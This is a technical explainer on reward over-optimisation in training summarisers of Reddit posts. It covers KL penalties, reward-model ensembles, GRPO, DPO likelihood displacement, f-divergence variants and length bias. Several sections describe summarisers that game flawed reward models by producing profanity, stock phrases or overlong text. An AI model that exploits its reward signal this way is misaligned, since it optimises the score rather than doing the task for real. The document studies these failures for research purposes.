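Gao and colleagues fitted these curves using a broad mix of instructions, not Reddit summaries, and their judge always chose the response it scored higher, whereas TL;DR labelers often disagree. Rafailov and colleagues later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits GPT-4's win rates for DPO and related methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. The general shape therefore seems to hold, but the 2022 constants don't establish a safe distance for a TL;DR summariser.

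### What the KL penalty can and cannot do

The usual defence is the KL penalty, and the 2020 experiment suggests that it works, since the models trained with a larger β did not collapse. But Gao and colleagues found that the penalty only slowed the model down, which had the same effect as stopping training early. In their runs, the judge's reward depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, regardless of the penalty. The penalty even widened the gap between the proxy's score and the judge's. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

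On TL;DR, developers who use the penalty still have to choose β. The right value depends on how good the reward model is, which they can learn only by asking people to judge the finished summaries. The penalty is also the same for good and bad changes of equal size, so a model is penalised as much for learning to include the poster's question as for learning to write "pls".

Stiennon and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model's errors by having labelers compare summaries from three of the models tuned against the early version. The training data for the final reward model included about 12,000 comparisons with such summaries. These labels cover the text on which the early reward model was unreliable. But the team reports results for the full range of β only for the early reward model, so it is unclear how far the new labels moved the turning point. Adding more ordinary labels improves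 a reward model slowly. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%.

### Several reward models instead of one

A quirk in one reward model, such as overrating "pls", might be absent from another. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google tested this idea in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) on TL;DR and two other tasks. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on the preference pairs to produce 25 reward models.

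The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out TL;DR comparisons. At the largest size, 3B, their average accuracy was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 summaries, they gave the top score to different ones more than half the time. The models' rankings of the tuned summariser's output also diverged as PPO training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons is therefore a poor guide to how a reward model will behave under optimisation.

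The proposed remedy trains on the scores of five reward models, combined cautiously by taking the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation. Suppose one model gives a profane summary 3 points and the other four give it 0. The mean is 0.6, but the median is 0 and the mean minus the standard deviation is −0.6, so PPO does not reinforce the profanity. If all five models give an overlong summary one undeserved point, however, every way of combining the scores still gives 1, and the error remains.

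Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models beat single reward models, and that ensembles from different pretraining runs beat those that shared one. Summarisers tuned for quality still became too verbose, because all the reward models in an ensemble made the same mistake about length. A summariser tuned for factual consistency on news articles instead wrote summaries that were too short. The quality measurements came from a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and from a prompted language model, PaLM 2, so human readers might have judged the summaries differently.

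Pretraining five separate models takes a lot of compute, and later researchers have looked for methods that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that share one network with several output layers, and others that average the parameters of several reward models into one. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that such methods start from a single pretrained model. The methods therefore lose the variety that comes from separate pretraining, which helped most in the 2023 experiments, and they offer no obvious protection against a bias that comes from the preference data.

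### Aiming for a good score instead of the highest

A different approach is to stop asking for the highest possible score. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, train a summariser to match the score of a good example, which they call a demonstration. For a post $x$ with demonstration $y_d$, the reward becomes

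$$R(x,y) = -\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_d)\big)^2.$$

A summary loses reward if the reward model scores it above or below the demonstration, so pushing that score to an extreme no longer increases the reward.

The demonstrations in the TL;DR experiment were summaries that annotators had confidently chosen for 22,000 posts. The summariser was Alpaca, a 7B model that already followed instructions, and a 70B Llama model scored the results from 0 to 1.

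| Model | Reward-model score | Length (tokens) | Factuality | Naturalness | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Alpaca before tuning | 0.45 | 115 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| PPO, no KL penalty | 5.64 | 95 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| PPO, β = 0.12 | 3.92 | 136 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Matching the demonstration's score | 4.17 | 138 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
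| PPO with a length penalty | 4.68 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Matching both score and length | 4.23 | 39 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.40 |

The model trained without a KL penalty (β = 0) scored highest in the table for factuality and naturalness. This is evidence against the 2020 account, which implies that such a model's summaries should degrade badly. Rita and colleagues suggest that their reward model, trained on several preference datasets, was good enough to work without the penalty. They also used LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters and may have limited how far the model could drift. On another task, writing positive film reviews, PPO without a penalty reduced naturalness almost to zero in the same setup. Removing the penalty is therefore dangerous with only some reward models, and developers may not know in advance whether theirs is one of them.

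The long summaries were more than twice the length of the demonstrations, similar to the verbosity that Eisenstein and colleagues found, but much of the excess length came from the starting model. Alpaca wrote 115-token summaries before any tuning, and PPO without a penalty shortened them to 95 tokens.

Matching the demonstration's score did not control length either. The summaries matched the target score almost exactly but were still 138 tokens long. Length fell to 39 tokens only when the researchers added it as a second quantity to match. The method controls only the quantities its users choose to match, and a summary that contradicts the post can still match the demonstration's score if the reward model overlooks the contradiction. The method also needs a demonstration for every training post. The judge gave nearly every tuned model 0.99 for factuality, more than it gave the summaries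 that annotators had chosen. Scores that close to the maximum can't show which method makes fewer errors.

A plain length penalty did almost as well in this experiment, once the researchers had tuned its weight. This result may not carry over to other methods. In Rafailov and colleagues' DPO experiments, correcting for length changed the balance between win rate and KL divergence but did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

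### Online reinforcement learning since 2025

All of these experiments are from before 2025, and developers have since adopted newer algorithms such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). PPO uses an extra network to estimate how well a summary should score. GRPO instead samples a group of summaries for the same post and compares each score with the group's average.

Comparing summaries within a group, as GRPO does, does not remove scoring errors. Four summaries might score 1, 1, 1 and 3, with the last ahead only because of an undeserved bonus for a particular phrase. GRPO then makes that phrase more common. Once all four summaries contain the phrase, they all get the bonus, so it no longer affects the comparison and the reward neither increases nor reduces the phrase's use.

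*HAEPO* (Trivedi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO, DPO and its own method, also called HAEPO, on TL;DR. HAEPO weights each sampled summary by its total probability. The study trained two small models, Llama 3.2 (1B parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (1.5B), with 1,000 supervised examples and 1,000 reinforcement learning updates each. Forty people rated the summaries from 1 to 5.

| Model | HAEPO | GRPO | DPO |
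|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 4.4 ± 0.7 | 3.9 ± 0.8 | 3.5 ± 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | 4.3 ± 0.2 | 4.0 ± 1.2 | 3.7 ± 1.2 |

The spreads are wide compared with the differences, so the ranking is tentative. The experiment is also weak evidence about reward models, because HAEPO and GRPO trained on a formula combining word overlap, similarity of meaning and closeness in length. The 2020 results with ROUGE suggest that a reward based partly on overlap would stop being useful fairly early, but Trivedi and colleagues don't report quality at different stages of training.

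The raters' comments are more suggestive of over-optimisation. Raters found DPO's summaries detailed and "dramatic" but too long, and disliked the occasional profanity in GRPO's. The over-optimised model of 2020 also tended to produce profanity. But Trivedi and colleagues don't report how many summaries contained profanity or give ratings for the models before reinforcement learning, so the profanity may have come from GRPO or from the Reddit text the models had already learned to imitate.

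## Why DPO can make good summaries less likely

As training lowers the DPO loss, the summaries that people chose often become less likely under the model, sometimes thousands of times less likely. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. It is a different problem from exploiting a separate reward model, which a summariser can't learn to do under DPO because there isn't one.

### How the loss can fall while both summaries lose probability

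The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected summaries. Training can widen that gap by making the chosen summary more likely, or by making both summaries less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. The table shows both cases for one preference pair, with β at 0.1.

| | Log-probability of chosen summary | Log-probability of rejected summary | Margin | Loss |
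|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −40 | −42 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Both fall | −50 | −72 | 2.0 | 0.127 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −30 | −52 | 2.0 | 0.127 |

The margin is β times the gap between the log-ratios. When both summaries become less likely, the log-ratios are −10 for the chosen summary and −30 for the rejected one, so the gap is 20 and the margin is 2.0. The loss drops from $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ to $-\log\sigma(2.0) \approx 0.127$, even though the chosen summary is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times less likely than before. The loss is the same in the last row, where the chosen summary is about 22,000 times more likely.

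A factor of 22,000 can come from a modest drop in the probability of each token. Spread evenly over 32 tokens, the median length of a chosen summary, it lowers the probability of a typical token from 0.29 to 0.21. It could also come from a single token that the model has almost stopped using.

*C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as underspecified, because the loss places only one condition on two probabilities. In its example, β is 1, the reference model gives the chosen summary a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.01, and the target is an implied preference of 10 to 1. Any two probabilities meet the target if the chosen summary is 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Both could rise, to 0.4 and 0.02, or both could fall, to 0.001 and 0.00005. (The paper prints 0.0002 for the last figure, which doesn't satisfy its own condition.) The two probabilities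 can't add up to more than 1, which limits how far they can rise, but they can keep falling towards zero.

### Why the chosen summary falls too

The missing condition explains why both summaries can fall, but not why they do. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, look for the answer in a single training step. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the chosen summary's log-probability, meaning the change in the model's parameters that raises it fastest, and $g_r$ the same for the rejected summary. A DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $g_c - g_r$. For a small step, the log-probabilities change in proportion to

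$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) \propto \|g_c\|^2 - g_c\cdot g_r, \qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x) \propto g_c\cdot g_r - \|g_r\|^2.$$

The gap between them grows by $\|g_c - g_r\|^2$, which is never negative, so the step never increases the loss. But the chosen summary becomes less likely whenever $g_c\cdot g_r$ is larger than $\|g_c\|^2$. This happens only when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected summary's gradient is longer. If their lengths are 1 and 2 and their cosine similarity is 0.8, the chosen summary's log-probability changes by −0.6 and the rejected one's by −2.4, in the same units.

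Two summaries of one Reddit post usually share names, facts and phrasing, so a step that makes the rejected summary less likely could easily affect the chosen one too. Jian and colleagues did not measure this on TL;DR. In a small test with a 0.5B model, the chosen responses first became slightly more likely and then less likely, and the expression above changed sign in the same way. The rejected responses became less likely throughout.

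### Where the probability goes

The probabilities of all possible summaries of a post add up to 1. If both summaries in a pair become less likely, other summaries that nobody compared for that post must become more likely.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three responses, A, B and C, with initial probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The training data contain one comparison, in which a labeler preferred B to A. Suppose training lowers A to 0.1 and B to 0.2. B is now twice as likely as A, as the data suggest it should be, but C has risen to 0.7 although no labeler saw it. If training had kept the total for A and B at 0.7, it could have reached the same ratio with A at 0.23 and B at 0.47, leaving C at 0.3.

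Unlike the summaries in this example, a real summary has a very small probability. If its log-probability is −40, its probability is about $4\times10^{-18}$, so the amount it loses is negligible. But the model uses the same parameters for every summary, so a step that lowers the probability of one chosen summary also lowers the probability of many similar ones that aren't in the training data. Together, these can account for much of what the model would have written.

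When DPO makes both summaries in a pair less likely, other texts become more likely. These may be better than either summary, or they may repeat themselves, leave out the poster's question or claim something the poster denied. The loss has no term for any of these texts, so it does not favour the good ones.

Jian and colleagues argue that when the chosen summary becomes less likely, probability shifts mainly to the output that was already most likely. They suggest that this could produce repetitive text, so a summariser that was already prone to loops before DPO could become more so. The evidence is thin, because their experiment used a single arithmetic question, 11 × 12. The most likely wrong answer did become more likely, but so did the chosen answers, so the experiment didn't test the case in which the chosen output becomes less likely. They also didn't count repetitions.

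### Four passes through TL;DR

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on Reddit summaries in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general chat model, on about 92,900 TL;DR preference pairs for up to four epochs (passes through the data), using DPO and two variants, χPO and SquaredPO, which replace the KL penalty with a different one. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's summaries with the starting model's on 512 held-out posts.

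| Epochs | DPO win rate | χPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% ± 1.0 | 51.2% ± 0.8 | 50.8% ± 0.7 |
| 2 | 45.0% ± 1.1 | 48.9% ± 1.1 | 50.6% ± 1.1 |
| 4 | 34.7% ± 1.3 | 48.3% ± 1.1 | 51.0% ± 0.7 |

Three more epochs of DPO training on the same loss turned a slight improvement into a clear decline, which meets the definition of over-optimisation for such methods. Ordinary overfitting may have contributed because these epochs reused the same preference pairs, but DPO models can also get worse within a single pass through the data.

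The gains were small from the start. Llama-3-8B-Instruct could already write decent summaries, while those in the preference pairs came from Reddit users and models from 2020. A model that already writes better summaries than the ones it trains on has little to learn from them, which may be why no method got past 52%.

Pipano and colleagues also tracked every chosen summary in the training data. After one epoch of DPO, a large share had become much less likely. Of all those whose probability fell in that epoch, 99.63% kept losing probability in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. DPO does not always cause such a persistent decline. A second experiment trained a 0.5B Qwen model on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions. In that experiment, 35.57% of the chosen responses that had become less likely under DPO kept losing probability through all four epochs, compared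 with 1.64% under SquaredPO.

The low β of 0.01 probably made the displacement on TL;DR worse. With this β, the gap of 20 in the worked example gives a margin of only 0.2 and a loss of 0.598. The gap has to grow to about 220 before the implied probability for the chosen summary reaches 90%. Training on a pair therefore keeps changing the model long after the chosen summary has become far more likely than the rejected one.

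### How χPO and SquaredPO change the loss

The KL penalty belongs to a family called f-divergences. Let $t$ be a summary's probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the reference model, so that $\log t$ is its log-ratio. An f-divergence applies some function $f$ to this ratio and averages the result over the reference model's summaries:

$$D_f(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, f(t_y).$$

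Putting this penalty in place of the KL divergence and repeating the derivation of DPO gives a loss with a new margin,

$$\beta f'(t_c) - \beta f'(t_r),$$

where $f'$ is the slope of $f$ and $t_c$ and $t_r$ are the ratios for the chosen and rejected summaries.

| Method | $f(t)$ | Slope $f'(t)$ | Value of $t$ where $f$ is lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $t\log t$ | $\log t + 1$ | 0.37 |
| χPO | $\tfrac12(t-1)^2 + t\log t$ | $t + \log t$ | 0.57 |
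| SquaredPO | $\tfrac12(\log t)^2$ | $(\log t)/t$ | 1 |

Pipano and colleagues give two conditions for a suitable $f$. The first makes the derivation valid. Assuming the slope of $f$ has a limit as $t$ approaches zero, that limit must be minus infinity. This ensures that the ideal model gives every summary some probability. Earlier work had also required $f$ to be convex, meaning that its slope never decreases, but Pipano and colleagues prove that this is unnecessary, and SquaredPO's $f$ isn't convex.

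The second condition, needed to avoid displacement, is that $f$ must be lowest at a ratio of 1 or more. The original objective penalises changes to the probability of every possible summary of a post, but Pipano and colleagues prove that the same loss also follows from an objective that penalises changes only for summaries in the preference data. Under that objective, raising the probability of an unseen summary carries no penalty. If some unseen summary has at least as high a reward as those in the data, the ideal model gives every summary in the data a ratio no higher than the one where $f$ is lowest. With DPO, each would keep at most 37% of its original probability.

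For DPO, the fall can be much larger. If the best unseen summary has a reward $\Delta$ higher than a summary in the data, the solution multiplies the latter's probability by $e^{-1-\Delta/\beta}$. With $\Delta$ at 0.1 and β at 0.1, the summary in the data becomes about 7 times less likely. With β at 0.01, it becomes about 60,000 times less likely. The data contain no comparisons with unseen summaries, so they don't determine what rewards those summaries should have.

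χPO comes from Audrey Huang and colleagues, who introduced it in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2025). According to Pipano and colleagues, that work analyses a case in which DPO displaces the chosen response and χPO doesn't, and it also inspired their comparison of one, two and four epochs. The extra $t$ in χPO's slope makes a rise in the chosen summary's probability count for much more. With β at 0.01, a chosen summary that becomes about 215 times more likely is enough for an implied probability of 90%, even if the rejected one stays where it was. DPO would need a factor of $e^{220}$. Once both summaries have become very unlikely, though, $t$ is close to zero and the χPO margin is almost the same as DPO's. χPO therefore makes displacement less necessary but does little to reverse it.

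SquaredPO uses the DPO margin but gives each summary its own coefficient, $\beta/t$. In the worked example, the coefficient for the chosen summary would rise from 0.1 to about 2,200 as the summary lost probability, so any further fall would greatly reduce the margin. Lowering the rejected summary's probability increases the margin easily. With β at 0.01 and the chosen summary's probability unchanged, making the rejected one 55 times less likely is enough to reach 90%. Raising the chosen summary's probability adds very little to the margin, and the loss begins to discourage it beyond a factor of $e$, or about 2.7.

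All three methods used a β of 0.01, but DPO needs a log-ratio gap of about 220 to reach 90%, while SquaredPO needs only 4. DPO would need a β of about 0.55 to reach 90% at a gap of 4. SquaredPO's win rate may therefore have stayed steady mainly because the method held the model close to its starting point, since an unchanged model would score 50%. Running DPO with a larger β, or comparing the methods at equal KL divergence, would help to test this explanation.

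Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for SquaredPO. They present this as a reason to expect more from SquaredPO, but they did not tune DPO's β to avoid the decline either. All their runs used LoRA, so full fine-tuning might behave differently. Their theory describes ideal solutions rather than the path training takes, and it proves that the condition on $f$ is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient. Chosen summaries still lost some probability under SquaredPO.

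### Keeping the pair's probability in place

Asadi and colleagues keep the KL penalty and add the missing condition directly. Their method, first called C-3DPO and later C2-DPO, discourages the two summaries from moving in the same direction. One version adds the penalty

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)^2,$$

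where $\lambda$ sets its strength. When both summaries fall in the worked example, the log-ratios add up to −40. With λ at 0.0002, the value that the team used for general chat, the penalty is 0.32, more than twice the remaining DPO loss. When the chosen summary rises by 10 and the rejected one falls by 10, the penalty is zero. The two solutions no longer cost the same.

Another version keeps the sum of the two probabilities constant, as in the example with A, B and C, so the chosen summary can gain at most the rejected summary's starting probability. In the worked example, the rejected summary starts with 13.5% of the chosen summary's probability, so the chosen one can become at most 13.5% more likely.

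Asadi and colleagues tested C2-DPO on TL;DR posts about relationships, using GPT-J, an older 6B model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the model's summaries with the ones people had preferred and judged which were more concise and precise. C2-DPO beat DPO at higher sampling temperatures, where less likely tokens appear more often. This fits the idea that DPO moves probability to poor alternatives, but Claude was not asked to identify particular errors.

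### Win rate against KL divergence

Likelihood displacement and KL divergence both come from log-ratios, but displacement uses the summaries in the training data, while KL divergence uses summaries that the tuned model writes. A model can therefore show a large KL divergence because its own summaries have become much more likely, even as the chosen summaries have become less likely.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested whether near-ties in the data affect the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. They plotted one against the other, as Rafailov and colleagues did in their scaling study. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the chosen summaries, then trained it with DPO at several values of β. They compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones using PairRM, a reward model that agreed well with GPT-4's judgements,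 and estimated KL divergence from 256 outputs.

TL;DR labels don't include ties, so Chen and colleagues used a DPO model to choose pairs to treat as ties. They took the pair with the smallest margin for each post, which gave about 14,000 pairs, or 15% of the data. Training with these pairs kept the model closer to the reference model but lowered its win rate at nearly every level of KL divergence, so a smaller KL divergence doesn't guarantee better summaries. The best DPO summariser was trained without these ties.

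The reason lies in what a preference label implies. If a share $\gamma$ of people would prefer the chosen summary, the ideal gap between the log-ratios is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

If people are evenly split between the two summaries, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the gap should be zero. If 80% would prefer the chosen summary, the gap should be about 14 with β at 0.1, or 139 with β at 0.01. But ordinary DPO treats a single labeler's choice as certain, so the loss on that pair keeps falling however wide the gap becomes.

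Chen and colleagues also built two DPO variants that assign a probability to ties. When trained on data that included tied pairs, these variants reached win rates similar to those of ordinary DPO trained without them, but with a lower KL divergence from the reference model. This suggests that some of DPO's movement away from that model brings no benefit. The study didn't track the probability of the chosen summaries, so it can't show whether displacement accounts for this extra movement.

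### Does displacement cause bad summaries?

The TL;DR experiment by Pipano and colleagues gives some support for a causal link. DPO, χPO and SquaredPO ranked in the order the theory predicts, with the method most prone to displacement doing worst. Noam Razin and colleagues also show how harm could arise. Jian and colleagues describe that analysis as proving that DPO can move probability towards undesirable outputs, but only for single-token responses. The proof therefore doesn't cover summaries, which have dozens of tokens, each changing the probabilities of those that follow.

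The timing in the TL;DR experiment is harder to explain if displacement, the fall in the probability of chosen summaries, simply makes a model's summaries worse. After one epoch, DPO had already made many chosen summaries less likely, yet its win rate was at its highest and slightly above SquaredPO's. The two models also scored almost the same on general chat benchmarks. If displacement does harm summaries, a substantial amount can occur before a judge detects the harm.

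Im and colleagues offer an explanation based on individual tokens. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback and measured the log-ratio of every token in the responses. Most were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in each response was typically around −10. A single token like that would account for the whole fall in the worked example. The log-ratio alone doesn't show whether this displacement is harmful. A model that learns to avoid a misspelling in a chosen summary will make that exact summary far less likely and still write nearly the same thing. But if the token is the "aren't" in "they aren't sexual dreams", losing it reverses the meaning.

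Im and colleagues also tested a penalty that keeps the pair's total probability steady, after adjusting for length. With DPO, it reduced displacement, mainly by affecting the outlying tokens, and raised the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 from 21.7% to 25.0%. The starting model had scored 18.8%, so DPO had improved the responses even with displacement. With SimPO, the penalty slightly lowered the same model's win rate, from 26.7% to 25.5%, so reducing displacement did not always improve the answers.

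Forcing the model to make the chosen responses more likely can harm it. When the team added a term to DPO that trained the model to keep imitating the chosen responses, its win rate dropped to 4.1%. In Lu and colleagues' TL;DR experiments, a hybrid of DPO and imitation also did worse than plain DPO. Asadi and colleagues observe that the best model usually comes from making some unseen responses more likely, rather than from making the chosen response as likely as possible.

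Making a chosen summary less likely makes sense for Reddit posts, because the labeler only judged it better than one alternative. It may still be mediocre, and a good summariser should often prefer something else. In arithmetic, by contrast, the alternatives to a correct answer are often wrong. On a set of school maths problems, Jian and colleagues found that DPO reduced a 0.5B model's accuracy from 44.3% to 35.4%, while their own method, which also encourages the model to produce the chosen answers, raised it to 49.3%. They called another of their tests summarisation, but it used UltraFeedback's general instructions, so it is weak evidence about TL;DR.

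The evidence therefore suggests that displacement is a risk factor whose effect depends on which texts gain probability. To test this on TL;DR, researchers would have to compare models at the same KL divergence, measure how much the probability of the chosen summaries had fallen, and read what each model wrote instead.

Win rates can't replace reading the summaries. DPO's fall from 51.8% to 34.7% means that GPT-4 preferred its summaries on nearly 90 fewer of the 512 posts. The rejected summaries might have repeated themselves, left out the poster's question or contradicted the post, and any mixture of these failures could produce the same win rate.

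## Summed rewards, long outputs and repetition

Repetition may come partly from how the DPO reward is computed. A summary's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so a longer summary contributes more terms. Lu and colleagues argue that this makes DPO models write too much. Long outputs aren't always repetitive, but a model that writes past the natural end of a summary has little new to add, and an earlier sentence is often the most probable continuation.

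### How length enters the margin

Let $\rho^t$ be the log-ratio of a single token, and let $T_c$ and $T_r$ be the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected summaries. The DPO margin is then

$$m = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T_c}\rho_c^t - \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T_r}\rho_r^t.$$

Suppose β is 0.1 and the tokens of both summaries have an average log-ratio of 0.1. Training has then raised both summaries equally per token, so the model has learned nothing about which is better, but the margin still depends on their lengths.

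| Chosen summary (tokens) | Rejected summary (tokens) | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 24 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| 36 | 36 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 24 | 48 | −0.24 | 0.82 |

In the first row, the log-ratios are 4.8 and 2.4, and β times the gap is 0.24, so the model appears to favour the chosen summary 56% of the time. With the lengths swapped, this falls to 44%.

Lu and colleagues call the reward overestimated in the first case and underestimated in the last. Those labels apply only when the log-ratios are positive. Under likelihood displacement the log-ratios are often negative, which reverses the bias. At an average of −0.1 per token, for example, the pair with the longer chosen summary has a margin of −0.24. At the start of training every log-ratio is zero, so length makes no difference.

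On TL;DR, the bias should be small for a typical pair. At the median lengths of 32 and 30 tokens, it would add only 0.02 to the margin, though some pairs differ much more in length.

### Sampling equal numbers of tokens

SamPO takes the length of the shorter summary, $T_m = \min(T_c, T_r)$, and draws that many tokens at random from both. The expected margin is

$$\mathbb{E}[m_{\text{SamPO}}] = \beta\, T_m\,(\bar\rho_c - \bar\rho_r),$$

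where $\bar\rho_c$ and $\bar\rho_r$ are the average log-ratios per token. In the example, SamPO uses all 24 tokens of the shorter summary and a random 24 of the longer one. Each set adds up to 2.4 on average, so the expected margin is zero whichever summary is longer.

The margin from a single draw can be far off. If the token log-ratios in the longer summary have a standard deviation of 1, the margin's standard deviation across draws is about 0.35, which is more than the 0.24 that sampling removes. This noise averages out over many pairs, but SamPO still has a 50% chance of skipping any given token of the longer summary, including an "aren't" that determines the summary's meaning. The margin also still depends on length, because the same difference per token produces twice the margin between two 48-token summaries as between two 24-token ones.

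Lu and colleagues also tried a version without the noise, which averages the log-ratios and multiplies the result by the mean length of the pair. They compared the versions on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges a model's answers to general instructions against its own. After a correction for length, a 13B model trained with averaging won 14.5% of comparisons, against 15.0% for DPO and 17.6% for SamPO. They conclude that averaging discards useful variation between tokens. Averaging did produce the shortest answers, at 283 tokens, compared with 339 for SamPO and 372 for DPO.

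### Training on pairs split by length

To isolate the effect of length, Lu and colleagues drew two subsets of 27,000 pairs each from UltraFeedback, the set of general instructions. The chosen response was always the longer one in the first subset and always the shorter one in the second. They trained the 13B model on each subset and averaged its scores on five benchmarks, which cover maths, instruction following, common sense, general knowledge and truthfulness. It averaged 49.7 before preference tuning.

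| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen response always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| Full dataset (61,000 pairs) | 52.0 | 52.8 |

DPO scored nine points below the starting model when the chosen responses were shorter. Instruction following fell most, from 37.2 to 6.0, while SamPO scored 33.9 after training on the same pairs. The content of the pairs therefore can't explain the gap, which is good evidence that DPO handles unequal lengths badly.

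The top row supports the argument less well. Lu and colleagues write that overestimated rewards degraded the model trained on longer chosen responses. That model still beat the starting model and narrowly beat SamPO, though it scored a point below the model trained on the full dataset, which had more than twice as many pairs. Training on the pairs whose rewards DPO supposedly underestimates caused the serious harm. None of the five benchmarks measures repetition, and the comparison includes no output lengths.

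### Which pairs move the model most

The paper's explanation is that pairs with overestimated rewards contribute more to training, which pushes the model towards long text. The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T_c}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c^t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T_r}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r^t)\right],$$

leaving out the post and the preceding tokens for brevity. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ acts as the weight of the pair, and it shrinks as the margin grows. An overestimated reward therefore reduces a pair's weight. Lu and colleagues corrected an error in this equation after a reader reported it, but their text still describes the margin as the weight.

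The sums in brackets have the opposite effect, because a longer chosen summary contributes more terms. The next table multiplies the weight by the number of tokens, assuming that every token's gradient is equally large and ignoring overlap between the gradients.

| Pair | Weight | Push towards chosen tokens | Push away from rejected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen 48, rejected 24 | 0.44 | 21.1 | 10.6 |
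| Chosen 24, rejected 48 | 0.56 | 13.4 | 26.9 |

On this rough count, the longer chosen summary gets a 57% stronger push, because its extra tokens outweigh its lower weight. That advantage disappears once its margin reaches $\log 2$, or 0.69. Reaching that margin takes an average log-ratio of 0.29 per token with β at 0.1, but only 0.06 with β at 0.5, the value the team lists for TL;DR. If we count both columns, the pair with the shorter chosen summary moves the model more, by 40.3 to 31.7. Long chosen summaries can therefore dominate what the model learns to imitate, at least early in training, but not training as a whole.

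The same count may explain why pairs with a shorter chosen response were so harmful. In such a pair, two thirds of the update goes toward making the long rejected text less likely. A larger gradient from the rejected response is one of the conditions for displacement, so displacement should be worst in these pairs. Lu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the equation better than theirs, which is that such pairs contribute too little.

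### Length bias in the preference data

Whether pairs of unequal length make a model's output longer also depends on whether the preferred response is more often the longer or the shorter one. Lu and colleagues cite Singhal and colleagues (2023) and Park and colleagues (2024) for the finding that the responses people prefer tend to be longer. Reward models learn this pattern, and DPO can learn it directly from the pairs. Lu and colleagues also report Park and colleagues' finding that DPO models wrote responses almost twice as long as those in their training data.

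The strength of the bias varies between datasets. In UltraFeedback, the chosen response is shorter in at least 27,000 of the 61,000 pairs, so it is longer in at most about 56% of them. In TL;DR, the median lengths of the chosen and rejected summaries differ by two tokens.

If the summed reward were the main cause of long outputs, SamPO should undo most of the growth in length. The evidence from average lengths, in tokens, is mixed.

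| Model and task | Before preference tuning | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 (13B), general instructions | 262 | 372 | 339 |
| Llama 3 (8B), general instructions | 421 | 422 | 375 |
| Pythia (2.8B), dialogue | – | 250 | 113 |
| Pythia (2.8B), TL;DR | – | 54 | 70 |

SamPO removed about 30% of the growth in output length on Tulu 2, so most of it had other causes, such as a preference for length in the data. Llama 3's outputs did not get longer under DPO. On TL;DR, where SamPO's summaries were longer than DPO's, the two summaries in a preference pair are so similar in length that there was little bias to remove. The summed reward is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for long summaries of Reddit posts.

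The dialogue row points to a problem with stopping, not just a preference for detail. Lu and colleagues capped the Pythia models' output at 256 tokens, so an average of 250 means that nearly every DPO reply ran to the cap or close to it. The two DPO replies they print have fewer than 50 words each, so they were either trimmed or atypical, because at most about 3% of replies can have been that short. Training the model to imitate the chosen replies alongside DPO brought the average down to 41 tokens. The results don't give the supervised model's length, so it may have had the same problem before DPO.

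### From a long summary to a loop

Drawing on earlier research, *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) reports that language models tend to copy patterns from their recent text, that each copy makes the next one more probable, and that this effect is strongest for sentences that were probable to begin with.

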